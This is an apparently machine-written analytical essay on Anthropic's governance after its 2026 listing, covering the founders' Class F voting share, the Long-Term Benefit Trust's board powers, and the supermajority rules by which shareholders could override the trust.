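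The calculation also counts shares whose owners don't vote. If the holders of a fifth of the Class A shares skipped an election, Founder LLC would have nearly 56% of the votes cast.

### How much of the company the founders own

The founders' share of the profits is far smaller than their share of the vote. Based on the holdings listed in the amended S-1, the seven founders had about 1.67 billion shares in total after the offering, counting some options and stock units that had not yet become shares. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) put total shares outstanding at about 13.2 billion, which fits The Tech Portal's valuation of $1.1 trillion at the offer price. The founders therefore owned a little under 13% of Anthropic, worth about $139 billion at $83 a share.

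Each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million. Together they sold 23,648,646 shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026) gives the same total for all existing shareholders who sold, so the founders were the only existing shareholders to sell in the offering.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, their stake will fall to about 2.5% at the current number of shares, while the Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how Founder LLC votes. Founders may also keep the right to vote some of the shares they donate. Dario Amodei can still vote about 4.6 million shares that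 belong to charitable funds.

The pledge makes the founders less likely to use their control to enrich themselves, since most of the gain would go to charity. It also means they would personally lose less from a bad decision.

### Four of seven

The members of Founder LLC are founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, and each has one vote, whatever their job or shareholding. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted that any four members can decide how to vote the Class F share, although Libnanews reported that some decisions need a larger majority.

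Dario Amodei therefore can't use the share without at least three of the others. But four founders, who together own about 7% of the company, can fill the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. Amodei appears to hold one of those seats. As long as four members of Founder LLC support him, neither the trustees nor public shareholders can vote him off the board, though a majority of the directors could still dismiss him as chief executive.

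If fewer than four founders agree, ordinary shareholders can decide the outcome, because Founder LLC generally has to split the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided that enough Class A holders take part. For example, three founders might favour a merger while three oppose it and one abstains. If 70% of the Class A votes are for the merger, Founder LLC also casts 70% of its votes for it, and the merger passes that stage.

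The Legal 500's lawyer admired the rule because it settles a question that investors' voting advisers were bound to ask. It will rarely matter while all seven members vote, because seven people can't tie on a yes-or-no vote, but it would matter more if one of them left.

### When the founders' control ends

The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. The process of ending it begins once the number of founders who are eligible members of Founder LLC has stayed below three for 90 days in a row, so five of the seven founders would have to leave first. Libnanews reported that another 450 days must then pass before Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The two periods total about a year and a half. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

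Class E expires along with Class F. The trust's share does not expire, so after that the trustees would still elect a majority of the board, and Class A holders would elect the other directors and decide general matters.

The board would also become harder to replace quickly. According to KSL, it would divide into three groups of similar size, whose members would serve three-year terms. Only one group would face election each year. If the shareholders' three seats fell into different groups, investors would have to win at three annual meetings in a row to replace all three directors. Companies once widely used such staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since switched to electing every director each year.

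Zvi predicted that the trust "will run Anthropic once enough founders leave". The trustees would still only choose directors, so "run" is too strong, but nobody else would have comparable power over the company. Zvi expected this to happen long after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. Stubbs is in his late sixties and serves one-year terms, so a later trustee is much more likely to gain this power than he is.

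### Why Nasdaq calls Anthropic a controlled company

Under Nasdaq's rule, a company's controlled status depends on who holds most of the votes for directors, and Founder LLC has a majority only in elections for three of the seven board seats. Anthropic said it has controlled status because the trust has the right to elect most of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

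The Legal 500's lawyer instead linked the controlled-company status to the founders' Class F share, arguing that Anthropic issued it just before the offering so that the company would count as controlled as soon as it listed. That share may provide a second basis for the status, but the basis Anthropic gave fits the rule better. Anthropic's basis also means the status could continue after the Class F share is gone.

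The status lets Daniela Amodei sit on the nominating committee. It also lets Anthropic operate without a majority of independent directors or an independent committee to set executives' pay. Anthropic still needs an independent audit committee.

The usual argument for these exemptions is that a parent company or family with most of the votes also has a lot of money in the business, and so has its own reasons to watch the managers. That argument doesn't fit the trust well, because the trust has no money in Anthropic. The trustees' reason to watch the managers is their duty to the trust's purpose, which an independent nominating committee would have made easier to carry out.

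### The complaint about public shareholders

People who buy Class A shares get almost no say in how Anthropic is run. In a passage of the S-1 that Lichtenberg quoted, Anthropic told them that they generally cannot affect a shareholder vote or the election of directors "regardless of how they vote".

The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents American pension funds and other large investors, believes that every share of common stock should carry one vote. CII's *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* (2025) extended this policy to other arrangements that separate voting power from ownership. CII wasn't writing about Anthropic, but its argument applies. If four founders pushed through a project that destroyed $100 billion of the company's value, they would lose about $7 billion between them, and the other shareholders would lose $93 billion.

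By that reasoning, Stubbs's position is even harder to defend than a founder's, because he would lose no money if the company did badly. Anthropic deliberately gave the trustees no financial stake, but CII's principle makes no exception for that. An investor who accepts the trust has to believe that protecting the public sometimes requires giving power to people who don't own the company.

Anthropic justified the founders' control by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a filing that The Straits Times quoted. The seven left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since. Because they share control, none of them has the power that Elon Musk has at SpaceX. Their voting majority makes a hostile takeover very difficult, because a bidder who bought every Class A share that the founders don't own would still have only about 39% of the general vote.

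Outside investors aren't always the most likely threat to the mission, though the argument so far assumes they are. The Straits Times pointed to Meta, whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls its shareholder votes. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject. If a pension fund asked Anthropic's shareholders to back stricter safety testing, four founders could vote the proposal down, as Zuckerberg can at Meta. The trustees could not vote for it even if they all supported it.

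Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might have different interests from other shareholders. According to NDTV Profit, it also warned that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, and that its structure could reduce the value of the Class A shares.

Anthropic's new shareholders knew the terms before they bought the shares, and they paid a price above the original range. The complaint is therefore weaker than it would be if the founders had taken control after the listing. The internet company Cloudflare tried to strengthen its founders' control seven years after it listed, and the founders ended up in a Delaware court.

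Unequal voting rights are also common. Lichtenberg reported figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of share. Ritter also found that technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed slightly. This doesn't show that founder control causes success, because founders of the most promising companies are in a better position to demand it.

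If Anthropic joins a major stock index, funds that follow the index will have to buy its shares even if their managers object to its voting rules. Investors who tolerate extra votes for founders often ask that those votes expire after a set period, such as seven years, but Anthropic offered no such limit.

The listing did help small shareholders in one way, by making it easier to sue. Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue over how its directors balance profit against the public interest only if they own enough stock. The minimum in a private company is 2% of the shares, which would cost about $22 billion at Anthropic's offer price, but in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough. Many more people can now afford to bring such a suit, though it would still be hard to win.

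### A trustee's vote and a founder's vote

Stubbs's vote counts for somewhat more than a founder's in board elections. He is one of four people who fill three seats outright and nominate the director for a fourth, while each founder is one of seven people who fill three seats.

One way to compare a founder's vote with Stubbs's is by how often each would decide the result if everyone else voted by coin toss. A founder's vote is decisive when the other six split three to three, which happens in 20 of 64 combinations, or about 31% of the time. If the trust needs three of its four members to agree, Stubbs's vote is decisive when exactly two of the other three are in favour, which happens in three of eight combinations, or about 38% of the time. The figure would be the same with five trustees.

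These numbers are only a rough guide, because real founders and trustees talk to one another and often agree. They show that a group's size matters less than what it can decide. The trust's extra seat is the main advantage of being a trustee, and the founders' expected control of the nominating committee reduces that advantage.

Trustees can't vote on other matters put to shareholders, such as a proposal to merge Anthropic with another company. Delaware law requires the directors to approve a merger before it goes to the shareholders, so the trustees' best chance to stop one would be to advise the directors against it, though the directors would be free to ignore them. If the board approved the merger, Stubbs could give the shareholders his opinion of it, while each founder would have one of the seven votes in Founder LLC and could also vote their own Class A shares, worth about $20 billion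 at the offer price.

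## Can founders, employees or investors overrule the trust?

Stubbs's vote matters only while the trust keeps its powers. Anthropic has said since 2023 that if enough shareholders agree, they can change or end those powers without the trustees' consent. That would change the trust itself, while the trustees decide whether an individual trustee stays.

Outside investors almost certainly can't override the trust on their own now, because the founders hold too many votes. The founders could probably override it with the support of most outside investors. It is less clear whether they could do so with only employees' support.

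### The failsafe of 2023

Anthropic's post introducing the trust, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, called the override a "failsafe". Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a major change to the trust. The trustees could agree on it with the shareholders. Until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, the trustees could instead agree on it with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also make the change alone. The lawyers presented this third route as protection for shareholders against the trustees. They said the required supermajority would rise because experience with the trust would accumulate and a firm commitment would matter more as the technology grew more powerful.

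The same rules covered the trust agreement, the certificate of incorporation and the main contracts between the trust and the company. One of those contracts lets the trustees request any information they reasonably need, but Anthropic can withhold confidential customer data and refuse requests that would cost far more than they are worth. A supermajority could therefore reduce the trustees' access to information without abolishing the trust.

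Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large the supermajority had to be.

### Stein-Perlman's argument

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the conduct of AI companies on his site AI Lab Watch, argued that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had said that shareholders could overrule the trustees with a supermajority, but it had not published the size of that supermajority or who owned the voting shares, so outsiders couldn't tell how hard this would be. If a few friendly investors held most of the votes, even a high threshold might be easy to reach.

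Shareholders might be able to constrain the trust without voting. Trustees who know that investors could abolish it might avoid anything investors would seriously dislike. The trust could then keep its formal powers for years without using them.

Stein-Perlman also asked why Anthropic kept the details secret. He couldn't see how publishing a percentage would hurt the company unless the percentage was embarrassing, so he took the silence as a sign that the details were bad. This is the weakest step in his argument, because companies keep agreements with investors private for many reasons, and their lawyers rarely encourage them to publish more than they must. But he fairly complained that Anthropic was taking credit for a safeguard nobody outside the company could inspect.

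He accepted that someone might need to step in if the trustees acted illegitimately or the trust collapsed. He wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and promise to announce any changes to it.

### What the certificate of incorporation revealed

In June 2024, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave shareholders two alternative ways to approve a change to the trust. Both became harder in November 2025. Stein-Perlman described the 2024 certificate in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* after obtaining a copy, which Delaware supplies on request.

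| Way of approving a change | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups vote separately, and all must approve | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| All voting shares count together | 75% | 85% |

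Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, and Series A was Anthropic's first main funding round. The combined count excluded the trust's Class T stock and any non-voting preferred stock.

November 2025 was one year after the certificate's "Final Phase-In Date". According to the definition a reader quoted in the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that date was the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion.

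Changing these parts of the certificate also required the votes of at least 75% of the directors. On a board of five, that meant four votes, so once the trust had elected three directors, any change needed the support of at least two of them. On a board of seven, it would mean six votes, so any two directors could block a change. Stein-Perlman thought this gave the trust a lot of protection against changes to the certificate, but not necessarily against changes to the trust agreement, which was still private.

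Of the four worries he had listed about the trust, the certificate addressed one fairly well by giving the thresholds. He thought these were low until November 2025, and that their strength after that depended on who held the different kinds of stock. He also looked for hidden problems and found none that seemed serious, though he warned that he lacked the legal training to spot a well-disguised one.

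The certificate didn't settle his concern that Anthropic and long-standing shareholders might subvert the trust by using their right to sue the trustees. An independent person later told him that such rights were normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. The certificate also didn't explain why the trust had elected its first director, Jay Kreps, months later than planned.

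Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so neither would count toward a supermajority. Stein-Perlman tried to work out who did, but the public information wasn't good enough. He still tentatively came to think that the thresholds were reasonable.

The certificate also required Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days to respond before selling or transferring stock that carried half or more of the total vote. This protection is easy to overrate, because a buyer could gain a lot of influence with much less than half the vote, and five days is hardly enough time for part-time trustees to meet and choose a new director. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%.

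### The rule since the listing

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported a threshold of 85%, the same as the certificate's stricter figure for all voting shares together. But Anthropic amended the certificate that month, and the blogger loops could find nothing in the new version that let other shareholders override the trust. It included a procedure for turning the Class T share into an ordinary one, but this required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement.

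The newspaper and the blogger could both be right. Anthropic's lawyers had said that the trust agreement and the certificate followed the same amendment rules, so the 85% figure could have survived in the agreement alone. The older certificate was also confusing. Stein-Perlman noted that one clause seemed to make the Class T stock permanent unless the trust gave it up, and to stop Anthropic from weakening the trust until then, but another clause set out the vote needed to weaken it. He suspected that he had misunderstood something.

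Stein-Perlman had waited more than two years for Anthropic to make the trust agreement public, which it did on 26 October. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the trust and founder agreements were among the 33 exhibits filed with the S-1, along with five charter and bylaw documents.

News coverage of the filing focused on the founders' 50.1% of the vote, with much less about the override. No news report appears to give the threshold now in force, and it may no longer be 85%. The old method of separate group votes can't have survived unchanged, because it relied on preferred stock and Anthropic's five classes are all common stock. Libnanews reported that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment but did not specify them.

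It is also unclear how much weight the founders' Class F share carries in such a vote. Anthropic's S-1 gives that share 50.1% of the vote on "matters submitted to stockholders generally", and a vote to dismantle the trust may not be one of those matters.

Employees' Class E shares probably count in some way toward an override, but their weight is unclear. Popular AI (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that these shares vote on "specified protections", which fits Anthropic's own description of them as having votes on a few limited matters.

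Anthropic has planned for a future in which the Class T share no longer exists. According to the S-1, as quoted by Reuters, such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". An override would remove the trustees, but the directors would still have to weigh the public interest under the company's rules on its public benefit purpose. That would be true even if the share passed to someone who didn't care about Anthropic's mission. But the public can't enforce this duty, so it would be a poor substitute for trustees who can replace a director.

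### Who could reach 85%?

This estimate assumes that the threshold is still 85% of all voting power and that Class E carries no votes. Based on figures in Financial Express, the founders hold about 22% of the Class A shares. Outside shareholders, grouped here with employees for simplicity, hold the rest. If Class F counts in full, the founders have about 61% of the total vote and everyone else about 39%.

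| Who votes for the override | Share of the vote if Class F counts | Share of the vote if only Class A counts |
|---|---|---|
| Every outside shareholder, but no founders | 39%: fails | 78%: fails |
| All seven founders and half of the outside shares | 81%: fails | 61%: fails |
| All seven founders and two-thirds of the outside shares | 87%: passes | 74%: fails |
| All seven founders and 85% of the outside shares | 94%: passes | 88%: passes |

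The founders can block an override whether or not Class F counts, and so can a large enough group of outside shareholders. To pass one, the founders need about 61% of the outside shares to join them if Class F counts, and about 81% if it doesn't.

In practice the founders would need an even higher percentage of the votes cast, because the old certificate measured its thresholds against all outstanding voting shares. Not voting therefore had the same effect as voting no. If the owners of a fifth of the outside shares didn't vote, the founders would need support from the owners of about 77% of the remaining outside shares, even with Class F on their side.

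The two ways of counting give very different results once the founders give away their shares. If they donate 80% of their stock and the new owners vote it independently, the founders will have less than 5% of the Class A votes. With Class F, they could still block any override, but without it, outside shareholders could end the trust even if every founder objected.

Sales by Amazon and Google could weaken the founders' position sooner. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* reported that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting shares. If both sold everything to unaffiliated buyers, those shares would gain votes, and the founders' part of Class A would fall from 22% to about 15%. That is about the minimum they would need to block an override if only Class A counted.

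### Can founders and employees do it without investors?

After reading the S-1 closely, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that the founders will largely run Anthropic and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. He had the full document, so his reading deserves some weight, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple 85% vote.

In the example above, the founders have 61 of every 100 votes. Class E shares would add votes to the founders' side, but they would also raise the total and therefore the number needed to win. For the founders and employees to reach 85% without outside shareholders, Class E would have to carry about 159 votes for every 100 carried by Class A and Class F together, and every employee vote would have to go the founders' way. The founders' side would then have about 220 votes out of 259.

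Employees also own ordinary shares. If those shares carried 10 of the 39 votes that the example gives to outside shareholders, Class E would need about 92 extra votes instead of 159. Even then, a class with no economic value would hold almost half of the combined vote.

Mowshowitz's reading would make more sense if the threshold were lower. At two-thirds, Class E would need only about 17 more votes per 100. The reading would also make sense if Anthropic had kept separate group votes but replaced the old groups with founders and employees. A majority or supermajority of each group could then be enough, however the outside shareholders voted.

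The same rule might instead protect the trust. Class E might give employees a veto, so that founders and investors couldn't weaken the trust unless employees agreed. The phrase "specified protections" suggests something like this. Employees would add to the founders' power if their approval replaces that of outside shareholders, but limit it if both approvals are required.

Class E votes depend largely on charitable pledges, and Rijo reported that employees lose the shares if they join a competitor. The people with the most votes would therefore be current or former staff who had pledged a lot of money to charity. They may care more about Anthropic's mission than a typical investor does, and they would gain less from a higher share price.

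Employees also mostly work for the founders. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave unless he came back. The comparison is imperfect because many of them stood to lose money if the company fell apart, but it suggests that staff at an AI company will not necessarily side with independent overseers against a popular chief executive.

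### Is the override a flaw?

Critics such as Stein-Perlman object that the override lets people who stand to make enormous sums from AI remove the trust that is meant to restrain them. Those people would be most tempted to use it when the trustees were doing their job. If Stubbs and his colleagues appointed directors who kept a very profitable model off the market for a year, investors could lose tens of billions of dollars and would have a strong reason to vote the trust out.

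Trustees can be wrong too, and somebody would need a way to remove them if they became corrupt or incompetent, or decided that Anthropic should stop selling AI altogether. A court could intervene if they ignored the trust's purpose, but that purpose is broad enough to cover many bad decisions made in good faith.

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried goes further and argues that the override makes the trust workable. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported on *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper Fried wrote with the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had given guardians of a mission the power to overrule investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

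Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

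Fried and Reiter concluded that the directors had hurt the investors and their own cause. They reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's directors, who, according to press reports, fired Altman partly over safety concerns. The directors most worried about safety then lost their seats, and several prominent safety researchers later left the company.

Fried expects Anthropic's trustees to be more careful because a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove the directors it elected. He told Gioino that trustees would probably back down if investors strongly disliked their plans. The trustees could still push the company toward caution, within limits. He also approved of other limits on the trust, such as letting it choose only a majority of the board. He admitted that the arrangement was untested and that needing the trust's agreement could slow a fast-moving company.

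This effect worried Stein-Perlman. Both men expect trustees to hold back when they know that investors can remove them, but Fried sees it as moderation and Stein-Perlman as a loss of independence. Three companies are too few to show who is right, because that depends on how often the trustees would be wrong when they clashed with investors, and how bad their mistakes would be compared with the investors'.

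Unilever had other problems in those months, including an unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, so the dispute over Israel doesn't explain the whole fall in its value. Neither group of directors lost a shareholder vote. Unilever used its position as owner, and OpenAI's staff threatened to quit. Anthropic's founders and employees could put similar pressure on the trustees even if the override required 99% of the vote.

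The founders may also have an advantage in tied board votes. By loops's count, the certificate in force before the listing gave the trust four seats, which were those of Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan and the one Kreps had left empty. It also let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would usually have decided the matter if the six remaining directors had split evenly. It isn't clear whether this rule survived the listing. If it did, leaving a trust seat empty could let Amodei decide a vote that would otherwise end in a tie.

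### Does Fried's argument survive founder control?

Fried made his case in June 2026, before the public knew that the founders would get a majority of the general vote. He was thinking of a threat from investors, who mostly want the company to be valuable and have no particular reason to protect its managers. The founders also own a lot of stock, but two of them run the company and sit on its board. If the founders control the override, the people the trustees are meant to oversee can decide whether that oversight continues.

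Suppose the trustees elect directors who want Anthropic to stop selling to businesses entirely, and neither the founders nor the investors think the danger justifies it. The founders and investors can together override the trust under almost any plausible rule. Fried's argument applies well in this case, because trustees who expect to be overridden will probably settle for something less drastic.

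If only the investors object, the founders can protect the trust by voting no. Investors would find it harder to overturn a year's delay to a dangerous model than in the structure Fried described. But they would also lose the power that he thought would restrain the trustees, because they would have to persuade the founders first.

The hardest case is a dispute between the trustees and the founders. Suppose Stubbs discovers that Dario Amodei has hidden poor safety results from the board, and the directors chosen by the trust persuade enough of the others to dismiss Amodei. The founders then call an override to abolish the trust and reinstate him. Under the 85% rule they would need most of the outside shares, and investors alarmed by the hidden results could refuse. Fried's reasoning would still hold, because the founders would have to convince people other than the managers that the trustees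 had gone too far. If the founders and employees could act alone, they could abolish the trust for doing what it was created to do.

Fried has said that a governance arrangement should be judged over decades, not by who happens to be in charge. On that timescale, investors may get their power back. Once Class F and Class E expire, Class A will hold the entire general vote. If the 85% rule still applied, outside shareholders could end the trust whenever 85% of them agreed, which is close to what Fried had in mind. By then, Amazon and Google may have sold many of their shares to buyers who can vote.
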